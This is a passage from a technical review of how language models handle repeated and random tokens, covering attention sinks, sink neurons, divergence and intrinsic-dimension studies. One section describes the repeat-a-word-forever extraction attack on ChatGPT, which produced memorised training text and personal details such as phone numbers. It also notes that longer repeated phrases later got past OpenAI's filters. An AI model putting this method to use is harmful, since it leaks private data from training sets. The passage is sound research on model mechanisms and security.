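If long runs go through the same computation as first tokens, the same neurons should write the extreme values in both cases. To find these neurons, Yona and colleagues ranked the neurons of an early feed-forward block by how much each added to the BOS token's residual stream. They then set the top candidates to zero and kept those whose removal sharply reduced the extreme vector lengths in repeated runs.

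| Model | Copies needed | Layer, counting from one | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | 450 | 3 | 7003 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 | 7890 and 10411 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | 2 | 7310 and 8572 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 | 198 and 2427 |

In all four models, removing sink neurons reduced the vector lengths of both the BOS token and the repeated tokens. This is causal evidence that one or two neurons produce much of that length in both cases. In Llama 2 7B, the sink neurons are in the same block that Sun and colleagues identified by a different method.

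The theorem implies that the copy count depends on the repeated word and the prefix, but each model has only one count, so the counts are less exact than they look. The ninefold difference between LLaMA 1 and Llama 3 may partly reflect how strongly each model's early heads favour tokens that differ from the current one.

Yona and colleagues found such a preference in Llama 2. In its first-layer heads, a token's query and its own key are nearly at right angles, so the pair's score is close to zero and the heads attend more to any other token. The first token has no other token to attend to, so it gets its own value vector back, which marks it as first. A single neuron in the first feed-forward block, number 912, then separates first tokens from later ones perfectly in the study's data.

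This mechanism detects whether a token can attend to any token different from itself, and normally only the first token cannot. In a run with no prefix, none of the copies can, so the mechanism treats them all as first tokens. With a prefix, the heads attend much more strongly to the few tokens that differ from the copies, and it takes many copies to outweigh them. Yona and colleagues saw this first-layer behaviour only in Llama 2, so other models may detect first tokens in some other way.

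### Position, the BOS token or isolation

The first token of a normal prompt is often a BOS token, has the first position code, and can attend only to itself. Kiya and colleagues changed these properties one at a time and measured the effect on the sink rate.

The first experiment swapped the BOS token with the token at position 16 in the three models whose tokenizers add a BOS token. In Llama 2 7B, the sink rate at position 16 rose from almost zero to 0.76, while position 1, which now held an ordinary token, stayed at 0.92. Llama 3.2 3B behaved similarly, with 0.43 at position 16 and 0.89 at position 1. In Mistral 7B, most of the effect moved with the BOS token, as position 16 reached 0.64 and position 1 fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The BOS token and the first position can therefore each produce a sink, and how much each contributes varies by model.

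The other tests used text without a BOS token. In one, Kiya and colleagues rotated the first token's key as if it were at a randomly chosen later position. In another, they forced the token at position 16 to put all its attention on itself in every layer, as the first token must. The last column shows the sink rate when they forced this only in the first three layers.

| Model | Position 1, normal | Position 1, changed rotation | Position 16, normal | Position 16, forced self-attention | Position 16, forced in first three layers |
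|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Changing the position code never removed the sink, but the test altered only the first token's key, so rotary positions could still contribute through the queries. A test of the isolation account forced self-attention on an ordinary token in the middle of a sentence. The token became a sink, and its residual stream vector became extremely long. The effect also appeared at positions 8 and 32, and at position 16 in mathematics problems and general web text.

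The effect of isolation at position 16 appears weak in Mistral, but without a BOS token the model's first position is hardly a sink either. The effect is about as large as one could expect in a model whose sink depends mainly on the BOS token.

Forcing a token to attend only to itself in the middle or late layers had no effect. Doing so in the first layer alone produced nearly the full effect in Mistral and Pythia, but a sink rate of only 0.02 in Llama 2. This complicates the claim that the first attention layer marks the first token in Llama 2. The mark may be necessary, but the token passes through a second attention block before the feed-forward block that writes the extreme values. If it mixes with its neighbours there, the mark seems to be lost.

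### Identical values without isolation

Forced self-attention changes two things at once: the token puts all its weight on itself, and its output contains only one value vector. Kiya and colleagues argue that the second is what matters. They define value-non-mixing at position $i$ as

$$\{v_j : j\le i,\ \alpha_{ij}>0\}=\{v_i\}$$

Every token that position $i$ attends to has the same value vector as the token at $i$, so the attention output is $v_iW_O$ regardless of how the head distributes its attention.

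A first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output contains only one value vector. Either fact could explain its massive activations. A run of one repeated token separates the two explanations, because attention spreads over many copies while the output still contains one value vector. When the prompt contained only a repeated token, Llama 3.2 3B developed massive activations at every position, so a token doesn't need to concentrate attention on itself to develop them.

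Kiya and colleagues then put one different token into the run. When it stood first or second, only the first token in the sequence developed massive activations. When it stood third, the two copies before it developed them, but the tokens after it mostly did not, because attention was now mixing different tokens. The two copies also drew attention equally, so they couldn't both receive more than half of a head's attention. In Llama 2 7B, 65% of heads gave the first token more than half their attention on average when the different token came second, but only 8% did when it came third.

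This experiment also shows that real attention is far from the even spread in the earlier example. At the end of a 64-token run, a head that spread its attention evenly would give one odd token less than 2% of it. Yet in the Llama models, that one token kept the later copies from developing massive activations. The early heads must give it much more than an equal share, which fits Llama 2's tendency to attend to different tokens and the 1,000 copies that Yona and colleagues needed in that model.

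The evidence from the other models is mixed. Qwen2 7B followed the Llama pattern, with sink rates at the first token of 0.42 to 0.55 after the insertion. Mistral reached only 0.07 to 0.16, and Pythia never exceeded 0.006. For Mistral and Pythia, the result depended heavily on which tokens the researchers drew.

Pythia is harder to explain, because its first position is normally a strong sink even without a BOS token, and forced self-attention worked well in it. A single odd token may barely affect the later copies in Pythia, so they would stay close to the first-token state and divide the attention among themselves. In Pythia's attention patterns, the odd token and the token after it did receive less attention than the repeated tokens, as this explanation predicts.

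The effect of run length is consistent with this. When the odd token came first, Pythia's sink rate fell from 0.62 for runs of 16 tokens to 0.002 for runs of 256. Mistral's fell from 0.67 to 0.04, but Llama 2's fell only from 0.89 to 0.73. In Pythia and Mistral, a longer run would mean more copies competing with the first token. Part of the drop is an artefact of the sink rate, which uses the first token's average attention over all later positions. In a 16-token input, that average is 0.21 even when attention is uniform. Kiya and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they suggest that the similarity between the two tokens' value vectors may matter.

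In most practical cases, a run also can't strictly meet the definition of value-non-mixing, because a different token comes somewhere before it and softmax never gives that token a weight of exactly zero. The copies only approach value-non-mixing, so it matters how close they have to get. Kiya and colleagues propose a continuous measure of mixing for future work, which would connect their results to the convergence theorem.

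### Tokens that do not fit

A model can also process tokens like first tokens without exact repetition. Yona and colleagues found that for many tokens in Llama 2, the output of a single first-layer head was enough to determine whether the token looked like a first token. Different heads did this for different groups of tokens. They then built inputs from two different tokens that relied on the same head. After the second feed-forward block, the vectors had lengths of 18.4 and 16.5 for "Sch Com", and 19.0 and 14.3 for "elements description". Ordinary tokens other than BOS had far shorter vectors at that point.

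The second number in each pair is more informative, because a token in first position would have a long vector anyway. These pairs don't satisfy value-non-mixing, since two different words have different value vectors. They suggest that the later layers respond to a looser condition, in which the head's output resembles that of an isolated token. The heads may fail to tell some words apart.

In Llama 2, however, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create sinks, and Yona and colleagues conclude that other factors must play a part. These exceptions contradict the simple rule that any long run acts like a first token, but they are consistent with the theorem, which describes only what happens as the run grows without limit.

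The runs were probably too short for these particular words, either because some early heads gave the prefix an unusually large weight or because the amplifying block was especially sensitive to what remained of the prefix. It's unlikely that these words fail to develop massive activations even when they stand alone, because the few Llama 2 tokens that fail to do so are mostly rare characters.

The layout of the input may also have mattered. In their ablation test, Yona and colleagues repeated six tokens 1,200 times each: "Another", "one", "bit", "es", "the" and "dust". If the six runs followed one another in a single input, 6,000 other tokens came before "dust". If attention were spread evenly, those tokens would still have 83% of the weight at the end of the "dust" run. This can't explain "Another", though, which would have come first.

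A run of "dust" with no BOS token or other prefix would narrow down the cause of this exception. Every copy must then have the same state as "dust" on its own. If all the copies develop massive activations, the prefix caused the exception. If none do, "dust" is one of the few words that Llama 2 doesn't process as a normal first token.

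## How repetition leads to unrelated output

Researchers saw long repetition disrupt ChatGPT's output in 2023, well before Yona and colleagues traced the neurons involved. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied how much of its training text a model would reproduce word for word. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly matched text in a nine-terabyte collection of public training data.

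When given random snippets to continue, ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, seemed to reveal almost no memorised text. Only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to a memorised passage, compared with about 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that isn't conversational.

When asked to repeat one word forever, ChatGPT typically wrote it several hundred times and then moved on to other text. Much of this text was nonsense, but a small fraction was memorised. With $200 of queries, the researchers collected more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers or addresses. The automatic check for memorised text probably missed some, because it compared outputs with a collection that covers only part of the web. A manual search found web text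 in 150 of 494 outputs, while the automatic check had flagged only 70.

ChatGPT diverged into other text only when the repeated word was a single token, and the most effective words produced over 100 times as much memorised text as the least effective. In GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, whose token probabilities were available, the probability of another copy fell abruptly from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 copies of a one-token word. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% through several thousand repetitions.

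Training often packs several documents into one sequence with a special token between them, so the model learns to ignore everything before that token. Nasr and colleagues guessed that a long run of repeated tokens has a similar effect. In LLaMA 7B, the last-layer queries of repeated tokens quickly became similar to the query of the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which did not happen in ordinary generated text. But a query is only a projection of a token's vector, so two tokens with similar queries can still lead to different predictions. LLaMA 7B also diverged without producing any training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that covers the same experiments, still described the cause as uncertain.

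### Filters and later models

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the problem in August 2023 and published their findings that November. 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service* that ChatGPT then began to flag requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its terms of service. Neowin pointed out in *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* that the terms did not explicitly forbid such requests. OpenAI also filtered inputs that contained long runs of one token, but Breitenbach and Wood (2024) reported in *Bye Bye Bye* that some longer repeated phrases still made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge. OpenAI then widened the filter and added a time limit in January 2024.

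All of these measures act on the request, so the model behind a filtered chatbot may still process a long run of repeated tokens in the same way, even if the chatbot no longer diverges.

Later measurements suggest the behaviour persisted. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on its Gemini 2 models, reports divergence rates of about 69% for the 2.0 Flash models and about 59% for the 2.5 family. Roughly 0.2% of the emitted text was memorised. These figures don't cover models released in 2026.

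*Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) reports a divergence rate of 78% for LLaMA 2 70B across 500 different repetition prompts. It counts any output that stops repeating the requested token as divergence, whether or not the output makes sense. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the definition of divergence and on the words chosen. Hardly any real document repeats a word without end, so it isn't strange that a model stops, and the text that comes next is more informative.

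### From a false first token to a lost instruction

Yona and colleagues propose that a repeated token leads to unrelated output in several steps. In their account, the repeated tokens come to resemble a first token inside the model, and sink neurons give them extreme activations. Later layers then direct too much attention to them, and the model stops carrying out its original task. The evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the later ones.

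| Link | Evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A long run makes its copies resemble a lone first token | Convergence theorem; first-layer attention outputs in Llama 2 | Proof and measurement |
| Sink neurons give the copies extreme activations | Shorter vectors after removal of these neurons in four models | Intervention |
| Extreme activations draw attention to the copies | Attention maps of LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 | Correlation |
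| Misplaced attention makes the model lose the instruction | No direct test | Inference |

The attention maps cover four layers between the second and the thirty-first. In Llama 2 7B, copies of "the" received about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence does. An ordinary sentence has one main attention sink, but a long run of repeated tokens may contain hundreds, which would leave less attention for an instruction near the start. The model could plausibly lose the instruction this way, but the maps show only where attention goes, not what information is lost.

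Language models readily continue patterns, so a model that has seen 500 copies of a word should predict another even without an instruction to repeat it. Losing the instruction therefore can't fully explain why the repetition stops. The model must also lose access to the pattern.

The convergence theorem offers a possible explanation. As a word is repeated, the model's internal state at the last copy approaches the state it would have if the word appeared alone, and so its prediction depends little on the instruction or the earlier copies. This convergence should be gradual, but the probability that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct would repeat the word again dropped suddenly. The feed-forward block that writes the extreme values could turn a gradual change into a sudden one, because a small change in the direction of its input can greatly change its output. Outside researchers can't check this because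 the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct aren't public.

This account differs slightly from the comparison with a BOS token. A model that treated the run as a BOS token should start a new document on any subject, while one that treated it as a lone word should write something that could follow that word. The samples from ChatGPT fit the lone-word account better, since words associated with literature led to passages from novels and complete poems, and sexual words led to explicit text. The output is unrelated to the instruction but often related to the repeated word. This evidence is weak, however, because a model that could still detect the whole run would probably make the same associations.

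The account also explains why repeating a one-token word makes a model diverge more easily. A two-token word produces two alternating value vectors, so attention keeps mixing different information. The rule isn't strict, because Yona and colleagues found that some combinations of different tokens can also trigger the first-token state.

### Holding one neuron at its ordinary value

The best evidence that sink neurons affect the output comes from a repair that Yona and colleagues designed. In a normal input with a BOS token, the second token is ordinary, so the sink neuron has an ordinary value at that position. The repair saves this value and writes it to the same neuron at every later position, including those of newly generated tokens. The first token keeps its extreme activation and can still act as the sink.

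The published code for Llama 2 does this only for neuron 7890, although the model has two sink neurons. The code fixes the neuron's "up" product, one of the two numbers the neuron multiplies to produce its output.

Yona and colleagues present example outputs from before and after the edit to show that it works. Without the edit, one repeated word drifted into related words, and another turned into a passage about American history. They report that the edit reduces this problem but give no success rate, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

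They measured side effects more systematically by running five standard tests on three models. The table shows how many points each score changed after the edit.

| Test | LLaMA 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | +0.12 | +0.97 | -0.83 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | -0.02 | +0.01 | -0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | -1.83 | +0.24 | -1.11 |
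| WinoGrande (pronoun references) | 0.00 | +0.08 | -0.48 |
| AI2-ARC (science questions) | +0.26 | -0.18 | -0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That seems fair for the two Llama models, apart from the drop of 1.83 points. In Mistral, all five scores fell. If the edit had no real effect and the tests were independent, this would happen about 3% of the time, so the edit may slightly lower Mistral's performance. The tests show that the edit does little damage, but they don't show whether it prevents divergence, because they don't contain long runs of repeated tokens.

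The repair helps separate two explanations of the lost instruction. Even without any sinks, a long run takes attention away from the instruction because there are so many copies. The edit does not change the number of copies or the attention weights in the layers before the sink neuron. If the edited model keeps repeating the word where the original diverged, the number of copies alone can't explain the divergence, and the extreme activations must contribute. The examples don't show how they contribute, because Yona and colleagues did not report where attention went after the edit. The link from sinks to a lost instruction is therefore still an inference. A researcher could test it by blocking attention to the copies in the later layers while leaving the neuron unchanged.

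The edit would probably also fail when nothing comes before the run of repeated tokens. The second copy is then already in the first-token state, so the edit would save an extreme value and write it everywhere. This failure matters mainly for laboratory tests.

### Why some of the text is memorised

A false first-token state could explain why a model starts to write something new, but not why it writes a passage from its training data. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain the latter.

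Divergence may produce memorised text partly because it returns a chatbot to the behaviour of a model that simply continues text, which would require no special mechanism. The open models that Nasr and colleagues tested produced some memorised text when they continued web snippets, usually between 0.1% and 1% of their output. Chat training makes such text rarer without erasing it from the weights. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT, removed the last 50 tokens of each and had two models complete them. ChatGPT reproduced the exact ending in 3.5% of cases, compared with 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the later conference version of the study, also describes the attack as undoing alignment.

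A return to base-model behaviour seems to explain only part of the increase in memorised text. After divergence, ChatGPT emitted memorised text about 150 times as often as with the earlier prompts, and about three times as often as the base model did. Returning to base-model behaviour would therefore account for a 50-fold rise and leave a factor of three unexplained. The repeated words may have contributed to the rest, since some led to far more memorised text than others even when the model diverged. The two sets of prompts also differed in many ways, so the factor of three may have more than one cause.

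Ko and colleagues found that in LLaMA 2 70B, a sustained rise in prediction entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, came before memorised text. In their example, the model went from repetition through a stretch of high entropy to the opening of Psalm 23. Other kinds of divergence usually had a smaller or shorter rise. High entropy seemed necessary for memorised text to appear, but it was not sufficient.

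This is compatible with a return to a first-token state, because the beginning of a document is hard to predict. Once the model has written a few words of a well-known passage, the rest becomes easy to predict and the entropy falls. But Ko and colleagues measured output entropy but not the activity of sink neurons, so their result doesn't link the entropy to those neurons.

Yona and colleagues also give an example of possible memorisation in Pythia 12B, a model with public training data. After 50 copies of a short word, Pythia explained that 3D printing starts with a digital model, which software then slices into layers. They call this a rephrasing of a web page in the training data.

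The example is weak evidence of memorisation. The output is only about 45 words long, and its longest match with the quoted page is about five words, far short of the 50 matching tokens that Nasr and colleagues required. Almost any introduction to 3D printing would mention the same steps, so the model could have written this from general knowledge. The example does show that Pythia can produce fluent, unrelated text after a repeated-token run. To show memorisation, the researchers would need a long exact match, which they could search for because the training data are public.

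It's also unclear whether Pythia was in a false first-token state. Yona and colleagues identified sink neurons in four other models, which needed between 450 and 4,000 copies of the repeated token.

### Loops that a model starts by itself

A model writing a long answer may also repeat the same sentence or list entry, without being asked to, until it reaches its length limit. This is nearly the opposite of divergence, in which the model fails to keep repeating.

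Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, studied repetition loops in two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, using prompts meant to produce them. In one set of tasks, the models extracted structured data from long news articles. In the other, they repeatedly drafted, corrected and expanded their own text. An output counted as a loop if it had few distinct tokens, compressed easily and ran almost to the limit of 2,500 tokens. All runs on the first set of tasks and about 94% of runs on the second met these criteria.

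According to Xu and colleagues, some attention heads lock onto the most recent stretch of the model's own output. Their analysis explains why a loop is stable once it has formed. With rotary positions, the attention score $s_{t,i}$ between the tokens at positions $t$ and $i$ depends on their contents and the distance between them. If the text repeats every $P$ tokens, the contents and distances recur as well, so

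$$s_{t,i}\approx s_{t-P,\,i-P}$$

Each round of the loop has nearly the same attention scores as the round before, which makes the same next token likely again. This reasoning depends on the heads already attending mainly to the repeated text, so it doesn't explain how the loop begins.

LoopGuard breaks the loops by deleting the repeated stretch from the model's cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. It keeps the start of the prompt and a sample of the rest. This reduced the loop rate to between 1.3% and 2.7%. A version that pruned the cache whether or not a loop had formed still had a loop rate of 79.8%. These results show that the stored repetition sustains the loop. They don't prove that the locked heads are responsible, because deleting the repetition removes its influence on every head.

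In attention maps, these loops could easily look like the repeated-token runs in Llama 2, since repeated tokens receive a large share of attention in both. But a loop usually repeats a phrase or a longer fragment, whose tokens have different value vectors. Attention still mixes these vectors, so there is no reason to expect a false first-token state. Predictions also differ. LoopGuard treats a series of next-token probabilities above 0.9 as one sign of a loop, whereas Ko and colleagues found high uncertainty before memorised text.

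The effect of repetition depends on the pattern of the tokens, not on who wrote them. When a chatbot follows a request to repeat a word, it writes most of the run itself, and later layers process those copies just as they would process copies in the user's message. A single-token loop would also become a repeated-token run and might eventually end in divergence.

One output can contain both failures. In the example about American history, LLaMA 1 stopped repeating the requested word, wrote a few sentences about industrialisation, and then repeated those sentences over and over. Someone who classified the whole output as "repetitive" would miss where the model switched from one failure to the other.

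## What changes inside a model when the tokens are random

When the tokens are random, neighbouring tokens have different value vectors, so any head that attends to several of them outputs a mixture. In a repeated-token run, by contrast, attention averages copies of one value vector, so its output is that same vector.

Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens whose value vectors $v_i$ all have length $r$. In a run, the average also has length $r$. If the tokens are random and their value vectors are at right angles to each other, the length of the average is

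$$\Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\Big\|=\frac{r}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If a head spreads its attention evenly over 64 tokens whose value vectors are perpendicular and have length $r$, the average has length $r/8$ and doesn't resemble any one token's vector. Real heads don't spread attention evenly and real value vectors aren't exactly perpendicular, but later tokens in a random prompt are clearly far from value-non-mixing.

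The first token isn't affected, because it can attend only to itself. It usually remains the attention sink, with a sink rate above 70% in all four models that Gu and colleagues tested. The positions after it lose the patterns of ordinary text that later layers normally use, and how much they lose depends on how the researcher made the prompt.

### Four kinds of randomness

Take the sentence "The cat sat on the warm mat." and suppose that each word and the full stop is one token.

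| Method | Possible result | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws from the vocabulary | ierung Pacific }); ovich tmp lez Bedeut ства | Only the number of tokens |
| Draws by token frequency | of , the in said and the . | The usual share of common words and punctuation |
| Shuffling the real text | mat the on . warm The sat cat | Every word, and so most of the topic |
| Random characters | xq vjt;kz pw | Letters and short fragments |

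Roughly one word in 20 in English text is "the", but uniform draws from Llama 2's vocabulary produce it on average once in 32,000 tokens. Most of a uniform prompt is therefore made up of tokens that are rare in real text, such as word fragments, pieces of code and foreign scripts. Some neighbouring tokens may also be pairs that the tokenizer would have merged into one longer token. Researchers have to give the model the token IDs directly, since converting them to text and tokenizing it again can change the prompt.

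Drawing tokens at random according to their frequency restores the usual mix of words but not a topic. Shuffling a sentence removes only the word order, so a reader can still guess that the shuffled example is about a cat on a mat, and a model may be able to as well. Shuffled text is therefore not quite a degenerate prompt, and findings about it apply only partly to random tokens.

Random characters replace words with short fragments, a few of which recur often. None of the layer-by-layer experiments below used random characters.

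The word "shuffled" can also be misleading. If researchers shuffle all the tokens in a collection of documents and then cut the result into short pieces, each piece contains tokens from many unrelated documents. This amounts to drawing tokens at random according to their frequency in the collection, even though every token came from real text.

### The missing peak

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of shuffling to study *intrinsic dimension*, the number of directions needed to describe a set of vectors locally. For example, points along a bent wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though each point has three coordinates.

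One common way to estimate it uses only distances. For each of $N$ points, let $\mu_i$ be the distance to the second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to the nearest. If the points are spread evenly in $d$ dimensions near each point, the ratio exceeds $\mu$ with probability $\mu^{-d}$, and the best estimate is

$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_i \ln\mu_i}$$

An average logarithm of 0.1 gives a dimension of 10, and 0.05 gives 20. Cheng and colleagues used a version that compares more distant neighbours, often the 32nd and 64th, because distances to the closest ones are sensitive to noise.

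One study ran 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections through five models with about 7 billion parameters each. At every layer, it measured the dimension of the set of last-token vectors, one per sequence. The dimension was in the tens, although the vectors had 4,096 channels. In four of the models, it had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly ended by layer 20. In OPT 6.7B, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23.

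With shuffled text, the dimension of the model's vectors stayed low in every layer. Untrained models had no peak even on ordinary text. In the peak layers, small classifiers trained on the vectors reached or came close to their best accuracy at detecting swapped words and nonsensical replacements, but they were worse at recovering sentence length than in earlier layers. The peak therefore seems to mark the layers where the model works out grammar and meaning, which random tokens lack.

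Cheng and colleagues chose the neighbourhood size separately for ordinary and shuffled text, which could have affected the comparison. For Llama 3 8B, they used 32 for ordinary text and 128 for shuffled text on one collection of novels, but 64 and 16 on Wikipedia text. They showed that halving or doubling the size changed little, but these sizes differ by a factor of four. Since shuffled text had the larger size in one case and the smaller in the other, the choice probably doesn't explain a drop that appeared in every model.

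Baroni, Cheng and colleagues found the peak again in six models, three of them new, in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026). They also compared sentences that differed only in whether "and" or "that" joined their clauses. The nested "that" sentences had a higher dimension from around the peak onwards and were harder for the models to predict. Shuffled text is also harder to predict but has a lower dimension, so unpredictability alone can't explain why it lacks the peak.

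### When the effect appears in training

In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) generated 17-word sentences from a fixed template, with 50 possible words for each category. They then shuffled the words within each sentence, which removed only the order and kept the topic. In some versions they chose every word independently. In others they chose groups of up to four words together, which left fewer free choices.

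In trained Pythia models, the intrinsic dimension for ordinary sentences was about 25 higher when every word was chosen freely than when words came in groups of four. For shuffled sentences, this gap nearly disappeared at around step 1,000 of training, when the models also began to improve at language tasks. A model apparently has to learn to use word order before shuffling has this effect.

Lee and colleagues also measured *linear dimension*, the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the vectors. Shuffling increased this number. They conclude that linear dimension reflects the surface form of a text, while intrinsic dimension reflects its meaning.

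The increase could also come from the much wider range of final words in the shuffled set. The measurements used only the last token, and every ordinary sentence in the main template ended with a word for a job, while a shuffled sentence could end with any of its words. Baroni and colleagues warn that varied final tokens can affect dimension measurements in this way.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by ending every sequence with the same full stop. They took 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 15 tokens and another 1,000 of 500 to 600 tokens, shuffled the words before the final full stop, and ran the original and shuffled versions through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their linear measure, which estimates how many directions share the variation, tended to be higher for ordinary text than for shuffled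 text, the reverse of Lee and colleagues' linear result.

The same tendency appeared at the fourth token from the end, which varied between passages, so varied tokens don't reverse the effect by themselves. But in natural passages, the token at that position varies both before and after shuffling, whereas Lee and colleagues' template restricted the final word only before shuffling. The measures also differ, since a 99% cutoff counts many weak directions that have little effect on Haim and McNamee's measure. The claim that linear dimension rises on disordered text is therefore much less secure than the claim that the intrinsic-dimension peak is lost.

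### The opposite result within one prompt

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, measured the intrinsic dimension of the set of token vectors in a single prompt. On average, fully shuffling the tokens in 2,244 prompts of 1,024 tokens each raised the dimension's peak in the early to middle layers. When they shuffled one prompt in blocks of 256, 64, 16, 4 or 1 tokens, smaller blocks gave a higher peak. In Cheng and colleagues' work, by contrast, random order lowered the dimension.

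The contradiction comes from which vectors the researcher puts in the set, not from the models or texts. When Viswanathan and colleagues made both kinds of measurement on Llama 3 8B, shuffling lowered the peak for last tokens from different prompts and raised it for tokens within one prompt.

Their explanation isn't entirely consistent. It attributes the low dimension within an ordinary prompt to tokens sharing meaning, but the low dimension across shuffled prompts to last tokens sharing less meaning. A more plausible account is that tokens in a coherent text pick up related information from each other and so occupy fewer directions, while tokens in a shuffled text pick up unrelated mixtures. Across prompts, the last token of each coherent text represents a different meaning. Shuffled texts have little meaning to summarise, so their last tokens vary in fewer ways.

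In models with rotary positions, shuffling a prompt's individual tokens changes the order of the starting vectors but not the vectors themselves. The dimension before the first layer must therefore be the same for the original and shuffled prompts, so any later difference comes from the model's processing.

A second experiment lacks this control. Viswanathan and colleagues replaced 10% to 100% of the words in Wikipedia passages with random ones. The dimension rose noticeably at 10% and usually levelled off between 40% and 60%. The new words also changed the starting vectors, and some of the rise may come from a more varied set of words. Viswanathan and colleagues say that this test preserves the syntax, but that would require each replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word.

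Neither version of the measurement can simply be used to detect random prompts. Cheng and colleagues' version describes thousands of prompts together, so it can't classify a single prompt. The single-prompt version is reliable only for prompts of at least about 500 tokens, far more than the 64 that Gu and colleagues used. Its value also rises with the model's average next-token surprisal, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 in OPT 6.7B, so a high value may just mean that the text is hard to predict.

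### Rarely trained tokens

Drawing tokens uniformly from the vocabulary can introduce an effect unrelated to their random order. Developers usually fix the vocabulary before they train the model, and some tokens then hardly ever appear in the training text, so the model has little chance to learn useful vectors for them. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) gives this as the cause of *glitch tokens*, which can make a model produce erratic or incoherent output.

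Poorly trained tokens seldom matter in ordinary text, but a uniform draw is as likely to select each of them as "the". The tokens that failed to develop massive activations in the vocabulary probe by Sun and colleagues are a rough proxy for how common they are, since other poorly trained tokens may still develop massive activations. The tokens that failed make up about 1.6% of Qwen2.5 7B's vocabulary, so a uniform prompt of 64 tokens would contain one on average, and about 64% of such prompts would contain at least one. For Llama 2 7B, the figure is about 20%.

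*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes two ways to find candidates from a model's weights:

- Output vectors of rarely trained tokens tend to point in a similar direction, because the model learns to give all of them very low scores. Researchers can start with a few tokens known to be unused and look for others nearby.
- Input vectors of these tokens may be unusually short if training included weight decay, which gradually shrinks weights that other updates don't maintain.

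*MUTANT* (2025) used a cleaner reference for the first method: it added dummy tokens that never appeared in the training data, averaged their vectors and searched for the real tokens nearest to that average. Only someone who trains the model can do this. The paper also compared two tokenizers that shared 90% of their vocabulary. Using multi-word tokens for the remaining 10% led to far fewer suspect tokens than using more word fragments, so a list or rate of suspect tokens from one model doesn't carry over to another.

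GlitchMiner, a tool described in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, searches for tokens that make the model's predictions as uncertain as possible. It's a poor filter for experiments that measure uncertainty on random prompts, because it would remove tokens based on the same uncertainty the experiment is trying to measure.

A simple control is to exclude the suspect rare tokens, draw new prompts and repeat the measurement. If the effect disappears, those tokens probably caused it. Sampling tokens in proportion to their frequency in text also makes rare tokens very unlikely to appear, but the prompts then contain much more punctuation.

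### Punctuation

Full stops and line breaks can also develop massive activations and become attention sinks. If Sun and colleagues are right that these tokens are isolated because they attend mostly to themselves, the effect doesn't depend on grammar and should also occur in random prompts.

Random prompts contain few plain full stops if their tokens are drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, but about as many as ordinary text if the tokens are drawn by frequency. If one token in 20 is a full stop, a 64-token prompt contains about three on average, and 96% of prompts that long contain at least one.

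Shuffling keeps the number of punctuation marks but changes which tokens can attend to them. In "The cat sat on the warm mat." nothing follows the full stop, so no other token can use it as an attention sink. In "mat the on . warm The sat cat", four tokens follow it and can. A difference between the two versions could come from this new sink rather than from the lost word order.

Ending every passage with a full stop, as Haim and McNamee did, prevents part of this problem but may create another. In a 15-token passage, the last full stop is often the only one, and in some models it may develop massive activations. Its vector would then point in nearly the same direction whatever came before it, which would hide the effect of the context. Rescaling all vectors to the same length, as they did, wouldn't fix this.

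Researchers can exclude every token that contains punctuation or a line break when they draw random tokens, and they can leave the punctuation in place and shuffle only the words when they shuffle text. Dropping the affected positions from the analysis afterwards isn't enough, because later tokens have already attended to them.

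## How model design changes the result

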